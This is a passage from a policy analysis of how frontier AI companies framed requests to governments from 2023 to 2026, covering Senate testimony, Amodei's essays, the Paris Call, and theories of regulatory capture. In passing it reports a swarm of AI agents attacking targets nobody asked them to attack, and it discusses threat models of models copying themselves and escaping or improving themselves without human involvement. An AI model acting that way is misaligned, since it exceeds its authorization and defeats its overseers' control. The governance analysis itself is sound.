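By 2026, Google had a more concrete proposal for who should inspect frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes its plan for a new body that would oversee audits before companies release these models. Companies would no longer inspect themselves, but the body would depend on industry for its funding and part of its governance. A federal agency would supervise it. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also separates the national security risks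 of frontier AI from the economic and social effects of widely used AI, and assigns them to different regulatory systems. An aviation-style inspector would therefore cover only some of the harms that people worry about.

### Two optimistic essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for a common structure in two essays with very different styles, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). The essays appeared within weeks of each other in the fall of 2024. Both describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, could benefit humanity. Barkett treats them as attempts to establish a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from science studies for a shared public vision of a desirable future that technology makes possible.

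Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. First, the writer rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that most diseases will be defeated and the human lifespan will double. Second, the writer presents AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of particular investments. Altman, for example, sums up decades of contested research as "deep learning worked". Third, the writer concedes risks without letting them change the argument. Altman admits that the story will not be entirely positive, then adds that the upside is tremendous. Fourth, the writer makes the developers seem necessary without presenting them as businesses, and neither essay mentions revenue, investors or competitors.

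These claims matter for governance because a reader who accepts that AGI is coming anyway, and that only its builders understand it well enough to guide it, may never think to ask who should decide.

Barkett argues that two rivals with strong reasons to sound different would be unlikely to converge on this structure by choice alone, so it must come partly from the position they share. Barkett accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may also contribute. Genre is a simpler explanation. Barkett deliberately chose two visionary essays by chief executives for a general audience, and texts of the same genre tend to share a structure. A different kind of essay by one of the same executives would help separate the effect of genre from that of position.

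### Testing both studies on a later essay

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, covers safety, governance and social impact in a single argument. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in a data center. He then considers five dangers. The AI might turn against humanity, individuals might use it to build weapons, or a state or company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful AI might cause mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth, and rapid change might bring harms that nobody foresaw. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

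Parts of it fit De and colleagues' account closely. Amodei makes "surgical" intervention one of three ground rules for discussing risk. Anthropic already uses three of his four defenses against misaligned AI: training models to have good values, studying their internal workings, and monitoring them and disclosing problems.

The fourth defense is an exception, because it is hard to read as a claim that internal committees are enough. Amodei argues that careless companies can endanger everyone even if others are careful, and concludes that "the only solution is legislation". He also lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI to gain power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He writes that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies.

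But Amodei proposes his weakest remedy for the danger that comes from his own industry. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to guard against government surveillance. To prevent AI companies from abusing their power, he wants the public to watch them carefully, and he sees some value in companies promising not to do certain things, such as using their products for propaganda. He also never discusses legal liability, so the essay leaves open who would owe what to the victims of an AI disaster. On accountability for actual harm, De and colleagues' finding holds for this essay too, even though their rule against personal websites would have excluded it.

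Barkett's four moves describe this essay less well. Risks take up most of it, so they are no longer a brief concession. Amodei also writes openly about Anthropic as a business, mentioning that its filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year.

The first move appears here in a changed form. Amodei warns against "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk, yet ends by describing AI as perhaps the "hardest and final challenge" that a species faces. Barkett counts such a disclaimer as sincere hedging if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's does in this essay, because his uncertainty leads him to ask for only limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. However, he uses that uncertainty to limit what governments may demand of companies and doesn't similarly limit how fast the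 companies build. One could equally argue that developers who don't know whether their product is dangerous should wait until they know.

Amodei's reply relies on inevitability, the rhetorical move that survives best. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and writes that the creation of AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. Barkett complained that the earlier essays left out alternatives. Here Amodei considers one and rejects it, arguing that other companies would build the technology nearly as fast and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. But he thinks that denying those countries advanced chips could allow a few years for more careful work. Whether he is right depends on facts about chips and enforcement, which an analysis of his rhetoric cannot establish.

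Later in 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That title is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies are structurally compelled to present the pace of AI as fixed. One author is thin evidence, but it suggests that at least two of the moves Barkett identifies are more typical of optimistic essays in general than a result of the companies' position.

### What close reading can establish

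Close reading is most reliable when readers can check it against the text. They can confirm, for example, that OpenAI's committee made recommendations, or that Google wanted governments to be cautious about liability. Checking is harder when a quotation has no source. De and colleagues write that companies compare misalignment to "containment breaches" and "hazardous-material spills", but they cite no document for either phrase.

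The method can also identify what a text leaves out, such as who pays for harm. It cannot show why someone chose a phrase or how readers responded to it. De and colleagues suggest studying readers' responses with surveys and experiments.

De and colleagues also conclude that talk of participation often hides engagement that is only symbolic. To know that, one would have to find out what the companies did with the feedback, because an invitation to comment doesn't show whether anyone reads the comments.

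A more serious problem is that some interpretations can't be disproved. Google writes that leaving companies to set the standards for certain contentious uses of AI "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues respond that Google reinforces its authority over routine uses by treating these cases as exceptions. Barkett similarly argues that Amodei's modesty makes his vision more credible. Both readings are possible, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as evidence that a company seeks authority, nothing the company writes could count against that theory.

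Barkett's test for hedging is a partial solution because it specifies what a sincere qualification would look like. Accountability needs a similar test. A statement could count as accepting accountability if it identifies who must answer, to whom, and what happens if they don't. Anthropic's 2024 post meets the first two conditions, since companies would have to publish their policies and test results for the public and lawmakers. It is less definite about the third, because it calls for regulators to hold companies to account for obviously weak policies but doesn't specify how.

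### Are internal controls real governance?

The companies can reply that De and colleagues undervalue internal governance. A rule that changes what a company does is governance whether or not a legislature wrote it. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, the company therefore released Claude Opus 4 with additional protections that cost money and that no law required.

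A company's internal rules can also lead to regulation. Anthropic described its policy as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and these have served as a foundation for regulation. Anthropic has also asked for binding rules, and it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In June 2026, it said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. De and colleagues' description of companies that favor light regulation therefore fit Anthropic better in July 2025 than a year later.

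The weakness of internal rules is that the company can change them. Amodei notes that nothing requires developers to keep their filters against biological weapons, and worries that competition will tempt them to remove the filters to save money. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy, GovAI feared other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping promises a company would not follow in practice.

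Binding transparency rules solve part of this problem, because a company can no longer decide to stop publishing. But they mainly ensure that companies explain themselves, and don't settle who compensates the people harmed. The frameworks that SB 53 requires also concern catastrophic risks, such as those that could contribute to mass casualties. A developer could fully describe its plans for preventing a chatbot-assisted plague without having to explain what went wrong to the man who took too many painkillers.

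## What the companies asked governments to do, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers' requests to governments can be compared by what harm the speaker names, what rule the speaker wants, who would enforce it, and what the request leaves out. These requests changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and not always toward more regulation. Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models, told senators two years later that prior approval would be disastrous, and in 2026 endorsed a call to slow the whole industry down. Anthropic first asked for transparency rules and later for a government veto over dangerous models.

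This section discusses selected statements, mostly prominent ones addressed to American officials. They show what executives requested on particular occasions but do not measure a trend.

### Licenses and audits in 2023

On May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Brew (2023), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an AI copy of his voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT. The statement warned of exploited personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

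Altman's proposals dealt with other dangers. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specific rules, he offered three. The first was an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The transcript on Hygonews gives the other two. Altman wanted safety standards with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

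Altman's plan was demanding. A company that failed would lose its license, whereas Anthropic's 2024 post on targeted regulation was vague about what would happen to a company with a weak safety policy. Altman's plan also applied at an earlier stage than most later ones. Tech Brew reported that he suggested licensing and testing for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capability, so the agency would have had a say before a model was finished.

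A high enough threshold would exempt everything on the market, including OpenAI's own products, while a low one would burden small competitors who could not afford the paperwork. The three rules also did not address personal data, disinformation or inequality, the harms in Blumenthal's opening statement. This was partly because Altman was answering a question from Kennedy that had already raised the possibility that AI could kill people on a vast scale. Still, Kennedy had invited him to propose any rules he liked, and Altman proposed only rules about dangerous capabilities.

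### Competition with China in 2025

By 2025 a different president was in office, and the companies' requests had changed. In March, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy to keep the United States ahead in AI. All three presented AI as a contest with China, but they differed on regulation.

OpenAI proposed that developers who voluntarily partnered with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. It argued that these laws could help China by burdening American companies. Google also wanted a national law to override state laws (federal pre-emption), particularly for frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Anthropic, which did not ask for pre-emption, asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten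 controls on chip exports, and help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

When a company asks Congress to pre-empt state laws, it is talking about who decides and under what rules, so a careful coder would have to classify the request as governance framing. But the immediate effect may be fewer rules for the company to follow. A rise in governance language therefore doesn't show whether companies want more oversight or less.

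Altman, who had asked for audits and safety tests two years earlier, returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. The committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), quotes its chairman, Ted Cruz, as saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race". Cruz criticized President Biden's executive order for leading toward audits, risk assessments and certifications, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism.

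In his spoken statement, Altman said that he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks and asked for investment in infrastructure and for policies that would keep innovation in America. He did not ask for any safety rules. In the written version, he said that artificial general intelligence would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe". He described OpenAI's existing safety work, such as attacking its own models to find weaknesses, but did not ask for any outside check on it.

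Later, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes. Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so they would involve the government much less than a license would.

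The most widely reported exchange concerned prior approval. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) summarized Altman as saying that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", and contrasted this with his support for licensing in 2023. The question he was answering was more loaded than this summary suggests. According to the unofficial transcript on Coconote, he was asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". His answer therefore does not rule out support for a lighter process.

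However, this distinction doesn't remove the conflict, because a license that requires a model to pass tests before release is a form of prior approval. If Altman still supported a lighter version, the hearing was an obvious occasion to describe it. He told another senator that "there need to be some guardrails", but the details he gave were about legal clarity for companies and the ability to compete globally. Lima-Strong (2025) described the four executives as urging a hands-off approach, and called this a notable shift for leaders such as Altman. People disagree about why he changed his position.

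The harm Altman worried about had also changed, from a model escaping in 2023 to America falling behind in 2025. In his written statement, he wanted AI built on "democratic values like freedom and transparency" to prevail over an authoritarian version. This could count as governance framing because it is about who controls AI, but it concerns only which country leads and gives nobody in that country the power to overrule the companies.

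### Work and rights in early 2026

In 2026 the requests covered more subjects. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* offered ideas for an economy in which AI does much of the work, including a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. The ideas address the risk that ordinary people lose income and bargaining power while the owners of AI get richer. Governments would have to carry out most of them through taxation and spending, which makes them a different kind of request from a safety test. OpenAI presented them as a starting point for discussion, not draft legislation.

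Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 were more detailed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei argued that it was now time for binding rules because serious cybersecurity risks had been found in frontier models.

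Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply these rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These conditions partly address the worry about small competitors, because start-ups and universities would be exempt. However, a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would also be exempt.

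The proposed rules would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would fine violators in proportion to their worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeat offenses. The proposal is much more specific about enforcement than anything Altman requested in 2023.

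The testing requirement is less clear. In his essay, Amodei writes that a qualified third party should test the models. According to the framework's summary, developers should test their own models and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the results. Outside testing is the stronger safeguard because a tester can try something the developer never thought of, while a reviewer mostly checks what the developer has already done. A legislator who wanted outside testing would have to specify it in the bill.

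Anthropic's position on pre-emption was almost the opposite of the one OpenAI and Google had taken the year before. It argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Even then, it said, states should keep the power to regulate other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection.

Amodei's essay also makes requests beyond dangerous models, in long sections on work and civil liberties. For workers, he proposes wage insurance, which would make up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Government could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies", which presumably include his own, or by raising the tax on capital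 gains. He gives no rate for the company tax.

To protect civil liberties, Amodei wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons within the United States. He also wants to stop the government from buying data in bulk from private companies and analyzing it for surveillance. He proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. All three proposals would limit the state's power over individuals and have little to do with whether a model is safe.

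Some of Amodei's requests are for less regulation. He worries that drug regulators, who typically take seven to eight years to approve a new medicine, will be overwhelmed by discoveries made with AI. He asks them to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. In general, he thinks governments should regulate frontier models more strictly and many of their uses more quickly. There is a case for this, since dangerous models and promising drugs pose different problems.

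### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

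Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

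The remedy had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

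Government has a different role in each step. In the first step, it would turn one company's voluntary practice into a rule for all companies. Until then, Anthropic's evaluators would count as internal governance. In the second step, Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so Amodei is partly asking for permission. The third step is the only one that depends mainly on governments.

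The essay lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. None of the three steps deals directly with economic disruption. Amodei argues that a slower pace would give society more time for public deliberation, and the extra time might also help workers adapt. But the evaluators would check safety practices, not effects on employment.

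Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

These replies are weak evidence about governance. Neither Altman's sentence nor Musk's mentions a law, a regulator or a penalty, and people who agree that the industry should slow down can still disagree about who should make it do so. Altman's endorsement is consistent with his 2025 testimony, because an industry could set its own pace without governments approving models in advance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching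 it.

Karpf (2026) objected on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of a $30 trillion market. The argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since even a sincere executive who leads the race has an interest in where everyone else has to stop, which is a good reason to want someone else to decide.

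### November's plan for legislation

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, answered part of this objection by proposing a law. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But according to Stanton, he also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Stanton sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
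- Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, would test the models. Government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

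The second principle goes further than Anthropic's June proposals, which would have let the government block the deployment of a finished model. In November, Amodei proposed extending this power to training and to a company's private use of its own models. The change follows from his concern that AI will speed up the building of more AI, since much of that danger would arise inside the company before any customer had seen the product. It also brings him close to Altman's 2023 position that licensing should cover development as well as release.

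The speed limit could take the form of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The gap suggests that a law would make longer waits more practical, because a company that waited three months would fall behind its rivals unless they had to wait too.

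Amodei also wanted safeguards against abuse of the new powers. Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process to block a model, so that they could not do so secretly or arbitrarily. Competition had been the reason for avoiding prior approval in 2025, but he now proposed to manage it through stronger export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which would keep China from catching up while American companies waited.

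OpenAI's statement of the same day instead left developers to agree among themselves on a limit to superintelligence. By then the two companies were describing similar dangers but proposing different authorities to deal with them, so coding only the harms would make the two statements look nearly identical.

### The Paris Call

Three weeks earlier, on November 9, six countries and ten companies had signed a joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

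The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open who decides when testing is appropriate. If the developer decides, it can do almost anything and still keep the promise. Anthropic therefore signed a much weaker text than the one it was asking Congress to pass. The same is true of OpenAI. This is unsurprising, since a declaration has to suit everyone who signs it. Signing the Paris Call shows that a company accepts some outside involvement in principle, but it shows very little about which binding rules it would accept.

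### How the requests compare

The table compares the requests. "Missing" means that the request itself does not mention a subject, though several of the companies discussed those subjects elsewhere.

| Request | Main harm | Rule | Enforcer | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Models with dangerous capabilities | Licenses, tests, audits | A new agency | Work, privacy, compensation |
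| OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | Losing to China, conflicting state laws | Federal pre-emption | Congress | Mandatory tests before release |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | National security threats, Chinese competition | Government testing, export controls | Federal agencies | Power to block a model |
| Altman, May 2025 | Losing the AI race | Infrastructure, legal clarity | Unspecified | Any test before release |
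| OpenAI, April 2026 | Lost income, concentrated wealth | Wealth fund, trials of shorter hours | Mostly governments, through taxes and spending | Draft legislation |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Four catastrophic risks, job loss, state surveillance | Testing, power to block release, income support, civil liberties laws | Government and approved evaluators | Compensation, direct limits on company power |
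| Amodei, September 2026 | Self-improving AI, uncontrolled agents | Embedded evaluators, a slower pace | Companies first, then governments | A remedy for economic disruption |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared warnings | The signers | Deadlines, common risk limits |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Biological, cyber and control risks, self-improving AI | Tests, power to block training and release, speed limits | Government and licensed evaluators | Work, civil liberties |

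Among these documents, governance language grew most at Anthropic, whose requests also became more binding. The company wanted the government to be able to test models in March 2025, to block their release in June 2026, and to block their training by November 2026. OpenAI's record is harder to describe as growth. In 2026 it discussed power and the distribution of wealth at length, which it had hardly done in its 2025 submission and testimony, but in the 2026 statements described here it did not ask for anything as strict as the license that Altman proposed in 2023. For Google, one submission from 2025 and one endorsement from 2026 are too little evidence to establish a trend, although its plan for a federally supervised auditing body suggests that it too had moved toward outside inspection.

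The new requests also covered subjects other than catastrophe. OpenAI's April paper and Amodei's June essay both discuss work, and the June essay also has a detailed section on rights. For biological weapons and loss of control, Amodei wants officials who can say no to a company. For lost jobs he wants the government to spend money, and for civil liberties he wants laws that restrain the government. In most of these cases the company would have little to do, except perhaps pay more tax.

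By November, when the powers Amodei proposed were strongest, the list of principles no longer included work and rights. He may simply have been outlining a bill on frontier models and seen no need to repeat his June proposals. But a legislator who treated the November essay as a complete guide to what Anthropic wanted would write a law with no provisions for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Concentrated power gets the most uneven treatment. In June, Amodei compared the danger from AI companies to that from the East India Company, which grew powerful enough to act like a state. For controls, he proposed internal bodies such as Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, and regulation limited to the four catastrophic risks. An AI company that passed every safety test could become that powerful without breaking any rule he asked for.

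## What an imbalance of emphasis can signal

In its 2024 web articles, OpenAI used "safety" and its variants 38 times as often as "governance". In November 2026, Amodei's principles for legislation covered dangerous models but not work or civil liberties. Some people think patterns like these show that the companies want to look responsible, steer regulators or advertise how powerful their products are. Others think the companies' leaders are afraid of what they are building, or that each document is written to suit its readers and the company's lawyers. All five explanations predict a lot of writing about safety, so readers can't tell them apart by counting words.

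### Reputational cover

The charge of ethics-washing rests on an argument about costs:

1. A company gains customers, recruits and political goodwill by appearing careful.
2. Writing about safety makes a company appear careful, and it costs less than accepting an outside constraint.
3. Companies prefer the cheaper way to get a benefit.
4. Therefore, companies will write more about safety than about who could overrule them.

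The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives an example from 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on research and testing. But large parts of the tech industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required basic documentation and review from the largest AI companies, and only for a narrow class of advanced models.

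This fits the argument, but "the industry" covers many companies. A company could oppose a bill because it disliked constraints or because it thought the bill was badly written, and its blog posts about safety might read the same in either case.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) distinguish washing, pretext and framing. A company engages in washing when it promotes a practice as embodying a good value even though the practice does harm. It uses a pretext when it cites a good value to hide its real motive. Framing requires only selective emphasis. Critics can establish framing from a company's statements alone, but they need evidence of the practice's effects to establish washing and evidence of motive to establish pretext. The best objection to the reputational explanation is that many people who allege washing have shown only framing.

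### Influence over regulation

A company can also use safety to shape the rules it will have to follow:

1. Officials know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they rely on the companies to explain what could go wrong.
2. If officials see AI mainly as a new technical problem, they will tend to choose tests and standards that companies help to design.
3. Companies prefer those remedies to binding rules on data, labor or liability.
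4. Therefore, companies gain by keeping officials' attention on technical safety.

Yew and Judge describe how two claims about safety tests can work together. Companies present the tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability seem sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes binding rules seem premature. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for public comment. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei called the nascency of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

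The two claims can both be true, just as a smoke detector can be good enough to justify leaving a building but not to prove arson. A better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they change their position as the science improves. Anthropic had changed its position by June 2026 and was asking for binding tests, which counts against the idea that the immature science had only been an excuse.

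Yew and Judge argue that a safety practice can protect people and also weaken the case for regulation, much as firefighters burn a strip of land in advance to limit where a larger fire can spread. They add that using AI models to supervise other models can make it harder to tell which person is liable for a failure.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews said agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, was an important way for the industry to affect policy. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came second, identified in 13 interviews.

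Three interviewees made observations that would help explain a shortage of governance and rights language, although these are the impressions of individual experts rather than measurements. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than officials do. An AI ethics researcher said that an outsized focus on generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses escape attention. A British policy expert worried that a political question in which many groups have a stake could become a technocratic one.

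Critics disagree about what the companies want from this influence. The popular view is that large companies exaggerate the danger to get strict licensing rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Most of the interviewees feared the opposite, that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Companies would ask for opposite things under these two views, so a critic should say which requests they expect before examining a company's statements.

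Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest, so influence alone is not capture. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured by early 2024. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, see a more serious threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they examined news articles about large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News articles are good evidence of what companies tried to do, but weaker evidence of what the law would have been without the companies' influence.

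*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with technical information. It examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed American regulations and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials this way, their comments should contain more technical information than other people's. But for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the view that comments alone let companies capture the information officials receive.

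This doesn't rule out agenda-setting, because an agency chooses its questions before anyone comments. Companies can also speak to officials privately. Wei and colleagues write that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If that is true of a company, an analysis of its public statements would overstate its support for regulation.

A harder problem for this explanation is that Anthropic asked in 2026 for a law that could block its own models, while the explanation predicts that it would ask for voluntary standards. One answer, suggested by the former congressional staffer, is that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a testing law would probably cost it less than it would cost a careless rival. But a company that sincerely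 wanted everyone to test their models would ask for the same law.

### Marketing by danger

In September 2026, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own technology could endanger humanity, journalists asked what the companies had to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by Garance Burke of the Associated Press, pointed to the coming midterm elections and both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies appeared to want public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

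Some commentators went further and argued that the warnings were advertisements:

1. Customers and investors pay for capable AI.
2. A warning that a model is dangerous implies that the model is capable.
3. Therefore, a company that wants customers and investors has a reason to issue such warnings.

One strength of this explanation is that it predicts which dangers a company will emphasize. A model that can break into a bank's computers sounds like it could also protect them, but a model that discriminates against job applicants just sounds defective. A company that uses fear to sell its models would therefore talk about catastrophe and avoid mentioning bias.

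However, frightened readers may decide to restrict the product instead of buying it. A call to slow down the whole industry is an especially odd advertisement, because prospective investors would expect slower progress from the company itself. They might still welcome a slowdown that protected the leading companies from competitors, but the benefit would then come from regulation, not marketing.

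The companies answered the suspicions in Burke's report. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply is useful evidence that its warnings did not begin with the share sale, but it cites only earlier statements. OpenAI cited an action, which would be stronger evidence if the pause was long enough to be expensive.

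### Sincere belief

The essayist Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the cynics on October 15. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.
2. Experts who do not work for the companies are just as worried.
3. A belief that people hold without a commercial motive does not need a commercial explanation.
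4. Therefore, the leaders most likely warn about catastrophe because they believe it could happen.

The evidence for the first premise is good in Amodei's case. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, he took part in a discussion of how to reduce the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped they could cooperate. His call in September 2026 for companies to slow down together was therefore a version of something he had wanted for nine years.

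To support the second premise, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% said safety research should have more priority. These figures may be somewhat high if worried researchers were more likely to respond, but the bias would have to be enormous for only company employees to share the concern.

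Alexander also mentions people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Such people have shown that they believe what they say, but not that their former colleagues do. Some of them quit because they thought those colleagues were not taking the danger seriously enough.

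Together, these points are strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Even some opponents seem to concede this. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. But Sacks, the Trump adviser, came closer to an accusation of self-interest when he dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

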